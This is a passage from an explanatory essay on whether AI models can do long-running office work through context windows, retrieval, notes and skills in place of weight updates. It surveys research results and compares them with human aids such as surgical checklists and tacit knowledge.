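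The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much context months of work experience would need. A screen recording at two frames a second and 250 tokens a frame uses 500 tokens a second, so a million tokens covers about half an hour and 10 billion covers nearly eight months of continuous recording. Text takes far fewer tokens. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day at work and thinks another 60,000, and it rounds the total up to 100,000, or about 35 million a year.

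By these figures, an eight-hour day takes up 14.4 million tokens as a screen recording and 100,000 as text. *Prosaic Continual Learning* requires compressing that day into 10,000 or 1,000 tokens of memories. A window of 40 million tokens would make most of that compression unnecessary for the first year.

Such a window would be expensive. Google DeepMind built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but decided not to release it because of the cost. Research would also slow down, because when a model works on a task for weeks, researchers have to wait weeks to learn whether a change to its training helped. Epoch AI estimated that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year, but Claude Fable 5.2 has the same million-token window as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Epoch AI used as its example.

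Epoch AI acknowledges that summaries lose tacit knowledge, which people have trouble putting into words. It suggests that models could use idle time to reorganise what they have seen, or store it as a trained KV cache instead of prose. This cache would sit outside the weights, but people couldn't read or correct it as they can a notes file.

### Searching the input by program

A model can also leave its history outside the context window and write programs to search it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, load the input into a Python programming environment. At first the model sees little more than the input's length and opening. It then writes code to search or split the input, and the code can call further copies of a model on each piece, then store and combine their answers. The whole input stays available, whereas compaction relies on the assumption that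 the model can safely forget some of what came earlier.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on several tasks. In BrowseComp-Plus, each answer depends on a few documents out of a thousand. In OOLONG, the model must classify almost every entry in a long list, and in OOLONG-Pairs it must consider almost every pair of entries.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
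|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (input too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

An ordinary coding agent with a file did as well as recursion at finding a few documents in a very large collection. Recursion did better when the answer depended on nearly everything in the input. The OOLONG-Pairs inputs would fit easily into GPT-5's 272,000-token window, so a larger window wouldn't have helped with those.

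Costs were mostly comparable with other methods, although a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer cost much more. The method also needs a model that can program reliably. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and extra levels of recursion tended to make its results worse. Training can help. Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved by a median of 28% after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks.

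Working out the clerks' unwritten rules is the kind of problem OOLONG tests, because no single invoice contains the haulage rule. A program could go through every bill the clerks paid without a purchase order and ask a copy of the model what those bills had in common. Recursive search doesn't store what it finds, so the assistant would then need to write the answer in its notes or repeat the search for the next invoice.

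### Putting experience into the weights

If the weights held the haulage rule, the assistant wouldn't have to load it or search for it. But training a network on something new can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what it learned earlier, because each piece of knowledge is spread over many weights that also store other things. People seem to avoid this partly because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap very little, while the rest of the cortex changes slowly. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training examples with new ones. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning is still a goal for his new company.

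Adapters avoid most of the problem by leaving the original weights unchanged. Methods such as Doc-to-LoRA aim to turn a document directly into an adapter, so that a model could use the document's contents without having it in the context window. Besides saving space, this could also help with a problem described by Morris (2025) in *Stuffing Context Is Not Memory, Updating Weights Is*, which argues that a model can read documents without learning to use them. The founders of Engram, in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, want to put a team's knowledge into the weights so that the model knows a company the way an employee of several years does. In the experiment with notes, however, Engram left the facts in text.

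Google has tried changing the design of the model itself. Its Titans architecture adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Google's later method, Nested Learning, gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". The models were also small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

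*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) extends this work with a sleep phase, during which the model takes in little or no new information. In the first stage, the model activates some unused parameters and trains them to reproduce what its faster-changing layers have recently learned, leaving the older parameters unchanged. In the second stage, called dreaming, it generates its own practice material and trains on it. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented this work to a wider audience in October.

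In a test of recall, a model was taught facts from 200 passages and then answered questions without seeing them. It answered 31.9% correctly before any teaching, 32.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 46.2% after sleep and 36.2% after sleep without dreaming. In another test, a model learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages absent from its training. In-context learning lost most of its gains when the languages came one after the other, while a model with three stages of consolidation kept nearly all of its gains.

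For facts, this is still a poor substitute for notes. A model with the right passage in its window would presumably score far above 46%, and a clerk could correct the passage if it was wrong. The translation result is more interesting because a language is partly a skill, and the model kept it without rereading the lessons. But these were small models on short sequences of tasks, which is far less than a model would have to learn in a year of office work.

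An unrelated method in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) has a model go over recent text several times before dropping it from the context window, refining a set of fast-changing weights on each pass. More passes helped the model reason about text no longer in the window. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) points out that those experiments used synthetic data designed for the purpose, so it was unclear whether the method would help ordinary language models adapt to new material.

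Learning in the weights has practical drawbacks too. *Prosaic Continual Learning* notes that a firm with its own version of a model may have to retrain it whenever a new model comes out. The provider also loses some of the savings from serving many customers with the same weights.

### Skills that are hard to write down

In the comments on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, one reader objects that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but can't learn to play as well as the best humans from the amount of material a human would use. On this view, notes are good for looking things up, but some skills can't be conveyed in writing. The post's author replies that Claude can play a made-up game from a description of its rules, and that it would improve if it recorded its mistakes and the reasons for them.

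Both may be right about different levels of skill. Written advice can plausibly turn a bad player into a decent one, but people have written chess books for centuries and their readers still have to practise. Nobody in the exchange had tested this by having a model play a new game several hundred times, keeping notes, to see where its improvement stops. The researcher Steven Byrnes makes a broader argument about ideas absent from a model's training.

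The author's other reply is that people may need long-term memory mainly because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once. A system that could hold a million might not need it. This conjecture is reasonable for facts but weaker for skills. Chess players more often go wrong because they don't see that a piece of advice applies to the position in front of them than because they have forgotten it.

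### Who chooses what enters the context?

Someone or something has to decide what the model will see. If people decide, they have to do the work again for each new job, much as the invoice pipeline needed the consultant. If the harness follows a fixed rule, such as summarising the history whenever the window is 80% full, it may discard a detail that later matters.

The usual reply is that models increasingly make these decisions themselves. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which Lambert co-wrote, gives a model its own context as a file that it can edit freely. In one run, the model kept a scoreboard of the other agents it was managing and edited it 163 times, while its context stayed at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. On BrowseComp-Plus, an existing model with this ability and no extra training was 11.4% more accurate than the best alternative and used 21.5% less computation.

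Shao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small model to manage its context, and its accuracy rose from 28.8% to 42.5%. A conventional harness that writes summaries, trained in the same way, came within 0.4 points of that but needed much more computation. So in this case most of the accuracy gain came from training, and the freedom to edit the context mostly reduced the computation needed to run the model.

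Models also differ in how well they manage their own context. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models replace parts of their history with summaries and retrieve the originals later. On questions about US government finances, with a window of only 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56%, against 21% when the harness controlled the summarising. Claude Opus 5.5 edited its context in just 4% of tasks. The benefits shrank as the window grew, although a small window may be a reasonable way to simulate a very long job.

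Devoto and colleagues still had some influence over when the models summarised, because they told them to consider it only once the window was 85% full. Without that advice, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often started much earlier, and with larger windows they scored about 8 points below the version in which the harness decided when to summarise. A developer could presumably train this habit away, since judging the timing requires no knowledge of the particular job.

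Missing records are harder to deal with. A model can use only the information it is given, and Epoch AI notes that long context will be of limited use unless firms digitise more of what happens at work. The warehouse books its lorries by telephone, so the reason for the haulage rule may not be in any file. Updating the weights wouldn't help, because training needs a record too. But if an assistant noticed the clerks paying these bills without a purchase order, it could ask them why and write down the answer.

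## Do people depend on notes, checklists and institutions in the same way?

A new accounts clerk who found out why the warehouse books its lorries by telephone would probably write the answer down too. People rely on written aids all the time, and one argument that AI can manage without native learning starts from this fact:

1. People forget things and can attend to only a little at once.
2. They still do large and reliable work, with the help of documents, checklists and organisations.
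3. AI systems can use the same aids.
4. So AI systems can do large and reliable work without learning in their weights.

The conclusion follows only if the aids replace learning. A clerk may do well with a manual partly because she also learns from every invoice she handles. In that case, her success shows how much a manual helps someone who is also learning, but not how well she would do with the manual alone.

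### Surgical checklists

Surgery provides the best-known evidence that a simple aid can improve skilled work. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals, in cities ranging from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Surgical teams confirm its items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

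The figures from before the checklist support the premise that skilled people leave things out. Teams completed all six of the basic safety steps the researchers tracked, such as counting the sponges and giving antibiotics on time, for only 34.2% of patients. Forgetfulness wasn't the only reason, since six of the eight hospitals had no routine of confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud. With the checklist, teams completed all six steps for 56.7% of patients.

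It is harder to show that the checklist caused the fall in deaths. The researchers did not assign it at random, and staff who know they are being studied may take more care (the Hawthorne effect). The checklist also arrived with lectures, briefings and visits from the researchers, and three hospitals had to change where patients got their antibiotics. At one hospital, teams completed all six steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% after it, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better recall of those six steps can't explain that drop, but the new team briefings or the extra care might.

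In an earlier programme by the physician Peter Pronovost, catheter infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days over 16 to 18 months, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared 109,341 procedures from a three-month period before adoption with 106,370 from a three-month period after it, at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths runs from a reduction of about a fifth to a slight increase, so Ontario may have had a modest benefit, but almost certainly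 one far smaller than the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues observed.

One possible reason is that teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations once reporting stabilised, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* questions such high figures. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Ontario also didn't require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of programme to introduce the checklist. Some people who had helped introduce checklists across Canada objected to the study's method and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods. Ontario also had less room for improvement because its patients started with a much lower complication rate. Even in the earlier study, the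 fall in deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, wasn't statistically significant.

A harness can probably enforce a checklist more strictly than a hospital can. The invoice program can block a payment until the model has filled in every line. It is harder to make sure the model did each check before filling in the line.

The surgical checklist's 19 items remind trained people of things they already know and include no instructions on how to operate. A model's general training may play much the same part as a surgeon's training, so the surgical evidence gives some reason to think that reminders would make a competent model more reliable. It is not evidence about whether reminders could replace a surgeon's years of training.

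### Knowledge held by a crew or a culture

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins gives aids a larger role in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), his study of navigation on US Navy ships. Close to shore, the team works out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the ship sight landmarks and call in the bearings, another sailor logs them, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position. Nobody does the whole calculation, and the chart contains the work of surveyors the sailors never met. Hutchins argues that the crew and its instruments together have abilities that no member has alone.

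On one voyage the gyrocompass failed as the ship was coming into harbour, and the team had to correct its bearings by hand. Over several dozen bearings, the team settled into an efficient, unplanned way of sharing the arithmetic. They learned this on the job, though perhaps this kind of learning would fit in a context window. The team also depended on slower learning. Sailors typically start by taking bearings and later move on to recording and plotting, so an experienced plotter has done the other jobs and can often recognise a bearing that looks wrong.

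Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success less to individual intelligence than to know-how that builds up over generations. One of his examples is the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows after an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members. They did without both for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. The example supports the premise that individuals depend on shared knowledge, but it is a poor precedent for keeping knowledge in files, because the Polar Inuit had kept theirs in their heads and had to relearn it from other people.

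### Instructions that weren't enough

Physicists write down their methods, but *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody Collins interviewed had managed to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced this type of gas laser in 1970. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later of five in North America. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or somebody had moved between the two laboratories.

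Secrecy accounts for some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always included enough to show that the work had been done, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. The early articles were therefore not a fair test of what writing can convey. A later one gave much more detail, including scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American group that set out to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and changed the material for one of the main components as a result.

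The builders also didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that the wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, which slows changes in the current. Someone who had seen a working laser would copy the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser wouldn't work. Other details mattered less than the instructions implied. One laboratory couldn't machine its electrodes to the curve given by a set of equations, but another filed them roughly to shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of these versions worked.

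Anyone who understands the problem with the wire can state the rule in a sentence, but the articles left it out because nobody had realised it needed stating. A model that writes notes has the same difficulty, since it can record only what it has identified. If it gets a haulage invoice right for the wrong reason, its note will pass on that reason.

Such details are part of tacit knowledge, which Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, describe as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Whether it can be formulated matters a lot for AI, because better records or good questions from a model can capture what people haven't yet written down, but a notes file can't contain what they are unable to write down.

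Collins leans towards the second view. He argues that even algebra depends on tacit rules, such as that an *x* in chalk means the same as an *x* in ink, and that a list of these rules would never be complete. Language models complicate this example because they learned to use *x* correctly in training, without anyone listing the rules. Models can therefore learn things in training that people can't put into instructions, but once a model's weights are fixed, it can't acquire more of this knowledge in the same way.

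### Bombs and sapphire

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, apply the idea to a much larger project. They argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons, drawing on the weapons' history and designers' recollections. If design stopped and nobody trained new designers, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and making them again would be closer to reinventing them than to following instructions.

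Their summary in The Independent describes how badly the physicists of the Manhattan Project misjudged the work. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

This evidence is less direct than Collins's. Designers who say that their skill can't be written down also have an interest in keeping their laboratories open. The closest thing to a test of written instructions is a case of spying. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) recounts that in June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the bomb that was meant to be comprehensive, with a detailed diagram. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Its scientists also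 had to produce the plutonium during those four years, so it is hard to tell how much of the time they spent recovering know-how that the diagram left out.

Physicists were considering sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A Moscow group reported measurements of its quality that laboratories in the United States and Britain couldn't reproduce. Collins (2001) attributes at least some of the delay in reproducing them to the tacit knowledge needed to make the measurements. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) recounts the same episode but calls the significance of such knowledge moot.

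### What organisations forget

Documents and routines may not be enough to preserve what an organisation learns. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), Darr, Argote and Epple studied a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza shops in Pennsylvania, all franchises of one corporation, with ten owners between them. The cost of making each pizza fell significantly as the shops gained experience, so they were evidently learning more than the corporation had told them at the start. But this knowledge depreciated rapidly, and it spread only between shops with the same owner.

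Staff turnover is an obvious possible explanation, since a cook who leaves takes her knowledge with her. López and Suñé note in *Turnover-induced Forgetting* that Darr and colleagues suggested it but couldn't confirm it statistically. An earlier study of wartime shipyards also found no significant effect of hiring and firing on productivity.

López and Suñé looked for the effect at a firm that cuts salted codfish, and recorded who worked each of 225 shifts. The work takes little technical knowledge, but beginners are slow because they are afraid of the saw. Productivity fell when the firm took on inexperienced staff, which López and Suñé attribute to dilution of the firm's knowledge. They count a worker's experience in shifts, up to 100. If six beginners join three fully experienced cutters, average experience falls from 100 to 33, although nobody has left or forgotten anything. The study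 covered one production line in one firm, but the mechanism is plausible wherever skill comes from practice.

Organisations don't always lose knowledge, however. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no depreciation. The firm's drawings and project files could be the reason, which would support the argument from human aids, but it could equally be that its engineers stayed longer than pizza cooks do.

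### Living with notes and no new memories

People with anterograde amnesia mostly can't form new memories, so they are a closer comparison for a model with fixed weights than the people in these studies, who all could. The most famous is Henry Molaison, long known as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides of the brain to treat his epilepsy. He kept his intelligence and many memories of his earlier life. He could hold a conversation and remember a number as long as he kept repeating it, but he forgot it once his attention moved elsewhere.

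Molaison could still acquire some skills, though he never lived independently. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he didn't remember having done it before. He later had a sheltered job mounting cigarette lighters on display cards. After six months he could do the work but couldn't describe the job or the place where he did it.

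Some people with severe amnesia do much better with aids. The neuropsychologist Barbara Wilson followed a man known as J.C., who had been a law student when a brain haemorrhage destroyed his ability to form new memories. He built a system of notes, a diary, a voice recorder and a watch with alarms, which let him live alone and support himself by repairing chairs. Like Otto with his notebook, he relied on his records for facts that other people remember. But the system took about ten years to develop, and his trade was a manual craft, which draws on the kind of learning that amnesia often spares.

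That kind of learning also helps patients to use the aids. A diary is of little use to somebody who forgets that it exists and has no habit of opening it. In Toronto, Eva Svoboda and Brian Richards taught people with amnesia to use a phone calendar by repeating the steps many times and gradually withdrawing the prompts. The patients couldn't rely on remembering the lessons, but they kept the habit of using the phone.

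Unlike these patients, a model with fixed weights can't even form habits after release, so its developer has to train it beforehand to consult notes, or the harness has to load them automatically. But it has a large advantage over Molaison, who lost track as soon as he was distracted, because it can still refer to everything in its context window. J.C.'s life is encouraging evidence that notes can support a great deal of ordinary competence without normal memory, but it doesn't show that they can support a career in law.

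### Readers who learn and readers who can be copied

People who use a manual need it less and less. By her second year, the accounts clerk opens it only for unusual cases, which she has learned to recognize, and she may have noticed where it is wrong. A model with fixed weights reads the manual for its thousandth invoice exactly as it did for its first, unless somebody has added a note.

This affects the premise that AI systems can use the same aids. People write manuals for readers who will learn from practice, so they leave out whatever practice will teach. The laser articles omitted the length of the wire, and the firm's purchasing policy omitted the haulage company. A file that is enough for a trainee sitting next to an experienced clerk may not be enough for a model. The firm could write a fuller version, but no human organisation has needed one. Tests of notes written by models are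 a better guide to whether a fuller version would work than people's experience with manuals.

Models also have advantages that people lack. Before approving a bill for £380, a model could reread two years of correspondence in minutes, which a clerk wouldn't do. It can also share its notes with every other copy at once. The pizza shops' lessons didn't reach shops with a different owner, but a chain that used one assistant could load the same notes in all 36 shops the same evening. New copies wouldn't lower the average, as beginners did at the codfish firm, because each would start with everything the existing copies had recorded.

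When notes are shared, a mistaken one spreads as quickly as a correct one. An experienced plotter can catch a sailor's bad bearing partly because the two have different backgrounds. Copies of one model that read the same notes are more likely to miss the same error.

People and AI models differ most in how they keep and pass on tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi worry about skills that disappear when the last designers die. A skill in a model's weights can outlast its first users because anyone with the file can copy it exactly, including the parts that nobody could put into words. A model that could learn such skills on the job would therefore have an advantage over people that notes alone can't provide. An assistant that relies on notes passes on only what it wrote down. When the firm replaces it with a new model, it retires every copy of the old one on the same day, and the new model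 has to interpret the notes without having handled any of the invoices.

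## Where do workarounds break down as the work grows longer?

In the first week, everything the invoice assistant has seen fits in its context window. After a year the history no longer fits, some of the notes describe rules that the firm has since changed, and a single dispute may take a hundred steps to settle. Long context, retrieval, notes and pipelines each run into a different problem as the work grows. Some of these problems come from keeping knowledge outside the weights, but others would also affect a model that learned in its weights.

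### Windows longer than a model can use

Most language models depend on attention, in which the model compares each token with every earlier one to determine which are relevant to it. A text of n tokens needs roughly n²/2 comparisons each time the model applies attention. A text of 10,000 tokens therefore needs about 50 million comparisons, while one 100 times as long needs 10,000 times as many, or 500 billion. The KV cache saves the model from redoing old comparisons, but the model must still compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so a sentence takes more computation to write at the end of a long job than at the start. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the text's length, so total computation grows faster than the length but more slowly than the number of comparisons.

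Money can solve that problem up to a point, but it helps less when a model accepts a long text and can't reason over it. GPT-5 failed almost completely at OOLONG-Pairs, the task about pairs of list entries, although the input fitted easily into its window. A list of 100 entries has 4,950 pairs and a list of 1,000 has 499,500, so the work grows much faster than the text. Looking up one passage is far easier. The advertised size of a window is therefore a better guide to how much text a model can search than to how much it can reason over at once. The assistant could probably find last March's email from the haulage company, but it might not notice that the company's bills had gradually risen over 600 invoices.

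Models can also weigh a long history badly. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sequences of related problems and found that models with their whole history in view relied too heavily on the most recent problems. In a Snorkel AI talk, also titled *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa describes a model forecasting bed frame sales in New York. After learning that its forecast was too high, the model lowered it. When the new forecast proved too low, the model went back to the first number instead of trying one in between.

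Models struggle with long inputs partly because of how they read them, and a harness can help with that, as recursive search did for GPT-5 on the pairs task.

### A proof about search

Many retrieval systems represent each document by an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the text. The numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. The system also computes an embedding for the query and returns the documents whose points are closest to the query's. This is fast even with millions of documents, because the system computes their embeddings in advance.

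Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on what this design can return. Suppose a store holds n documents, each search returns k of them, and embeddings have d dimensions and length 1. If some query exists for every possible set of k documents, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets and 2γ is the gap in similarity score between the wanted documents and the rest.

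In the proof, the required gap forces the query points for any two different sets to be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query points don't overlap. These balls all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows as the radius to the power d, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones.

With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, a system needs at least 52 dimensions to return any set of 10 documents, 425 for any set of 100, and 3,296 for any set of 1,000. Real systems would need more than these minimums. Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest that researchers use have about 4,096.

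How much this matters depends on what people search for. Nobody at the firm will ask for most of the possible sets of 1,000 invoices. For pairs of documents, the minimum is only 12 dimensions for a million documents. Weller and colleagues also estimated the best achievable result by letting an optimiser place the points freely, using the correct answers. Extrapolating a long way from small examples, they calculated that 4,096 dimensions would be enough for every pair from about 250 million documents, which is more than an accounts office will have.

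Actual embedding models fail much sooner. Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT from short descriptions of people's tastes, with queries such as "who likes apples?" and two correct answers to each. With 50,000 descriptions, leading models struggled to get even 20% of the correct answers into their first 100 results. With only 46 descriptions, the best model put fewer than 60% of the correct answers in its top two. The theorem can't explain that second failure, because freely placed points can handle those 46 descriptions in 12 dimensions and the models had at least 1,024. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that something else about the models must be at fault, and training one on similar examples hardly helped. A small firm may therefore never reach the limit in the proof, which no amount of training can remove, but even with 46 notes it could be affected by this other weakness,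 which might be fixable.

Other kinds of search avoid this weakness but have their own. BM25, an old keyword method, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. When the researchers replaced words in the 46 descriptions with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by more than 89%, against 39% for one of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 descriptions at once and answered all 1,000 queries correctly. Developers often use a fast search to find candidates and a model to read them, but the model can't recover a document that the search missed.

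### Not knowing what to search for

Better search doesn't help if the query leaves out what matters. Weller and colleagues mention a test that gives the system one programming puzzle and asks for others that use the same technique. A puzzle about train timetables and one about coins may have the same kind of solution but share almost no words. Anyone who could write the right query would already have worked out much of the answer, and the assistant had the same difficulty with haulage invoices.

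*ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tested 17 models on a related skill, applying a lesson without a reminder, and none scored above 66% overall. Models scored 75.0% when experience should have taught them to prefer something, but only 17.6% when it should have taught them to avoid something. This is worrying for an office assistant, because much of learning a job is not repeating what went wrong.

The same difficulty arises when a model has to choose among instructions. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) started with tasks for which people had written helpful instruction packages, called skills. It made the conditions more realistic in steps, first letting the model decide which skills to load, then adding irrelevant ones, then having it search a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially over these steps, even while the right skills were still available.

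### Notes by people and notes by models

Studies of skills also provide the best evidence on whether models write good notes. A skill is a file of instructions for one type of task, sometimes with scripts or worked examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills written by people. The skills could include expertise about a type of problem but not the answer to a particular one. With the skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. They helped most in natural science (28.8 percentage points) and least in mathematics (9.7), perhaps because models learn more mathematics in training.

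On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own skills before attempting the task.

| Model and harness | Change with human-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The models would have done better with no skills than with the ones they wrote themselves. Sometimes a model never opened the skill it had written, sometimes writing the skill took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skill contained errors stated with confidence.

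This result doesn't quite test whether notes can replace learning in the weights, though it looks bad for that argument. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the models wrote these skills after seeing the task and used them at once, so they had no experience to record. The size of the loss also varies between versions of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives a loss of only 1.3 points from an earlier version.

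More recent work shows that models can write much better skills when they don't have to get them right the first time. *Skill∞* (2026) starts with a generic skill and improves it automatically. On SkillsBench, the success rate was 60.7% with these skills, 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills the model wrote in a single attempt. If that result holds up elsewhere, the problem was that models wrote instructions without testing them, and a general-purpose harness can fix that.

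Instruction files for coding assistants provide a more everyday test. Over 60,000 open-source projects include one, such as AGENTS.md, to explain how the project works. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding assistants on 138 tasks from 12 projects that had such files. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4%, while model-written files lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was. The model-written files also raised costs by 23%. Files from stronger models were no better overall. The study used models from 2025, such as Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so newer ones may write better files.

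The assistants did follow the instructions. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But the project overview that most files contain didn't help them find the relevant code any faster. This suggests that notes help little when they repeat what a model can easily find out. The haulage rule is different because nobody has written it down anywhere else, and Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping the files for unusual requirements like that. The evidence on time and token use is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which the files saved both, but says that study didn't control for how the harness supplied the files.

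### When good notes go bad

Accurate notes can still do harm when a model applies them to the wrong kind of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) had a model repair code over 12 rounds and save skills as it went. The experiment changed only which tasks could retrieve those skills. This determined whether a skill that worked well on its own type of task raised or lowered overall performance. An assistant that applied the haulage rule to the stationery supplier would make this mistake. Restricting each note to its own kind of task is a simple remedy, provided the harness can identify the kind of task.

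A model that rewrites its notes after every batch of work can also lose details each time. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares notes updated this way with notes written once from all the experience, and finds that repeated updates make useful notes faulty.

Notes that were once correct can also become outdated. In one task from Continual Learning Bench, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars, and a model that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the model has learned becomes false. The model learns of the change and gets feedback on its wrong answers, yet Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep early, mistaken beliefs.

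Asawa suspects that written notes can make this worse, because a model may be more confident in a conclusion it has already written to a file. He offers this as an intuition, not a result, but it fits with a study of append-only memory, cited by Bronsdon, which found that outdated notes were worse than none.

### One error in a hundred steps

Errors compound in pipelines and in agents that work alone for a long time. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right and nobody catches any mistakes, the chance that the whole job is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000.

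Checking changes this a great deal. Suppose a checker examines each step, catches a fraction c of the errors, and sends the step back until it passes. If p is the chance of getting a step right on one attempt, the chance that it ends up right is

p / (1 − c(1 − p))

With p at 99%, the whole job succeeds this often:

| Share of errors caught | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
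| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Catching 90% of errors lets a job be about ten times as long with the same chance of success. This improvement is much easier to achieve than it might sound, because the model itself doesn't have to become more accurate.

The calculation assumes that the checker never rejects correct work and that each new attempt is independent of the last. The second assumption is often wrong. A model that mistakes a credit note for an invoice may well do so again, and another copy of the model may approve the mistake. Ordinary code can catch nearly every invoice whose lines don't add up to the total, but it can't detect that the firm never ordered the goods. Mathematics and programming suit long pipelines partly because their checks are unusually good.

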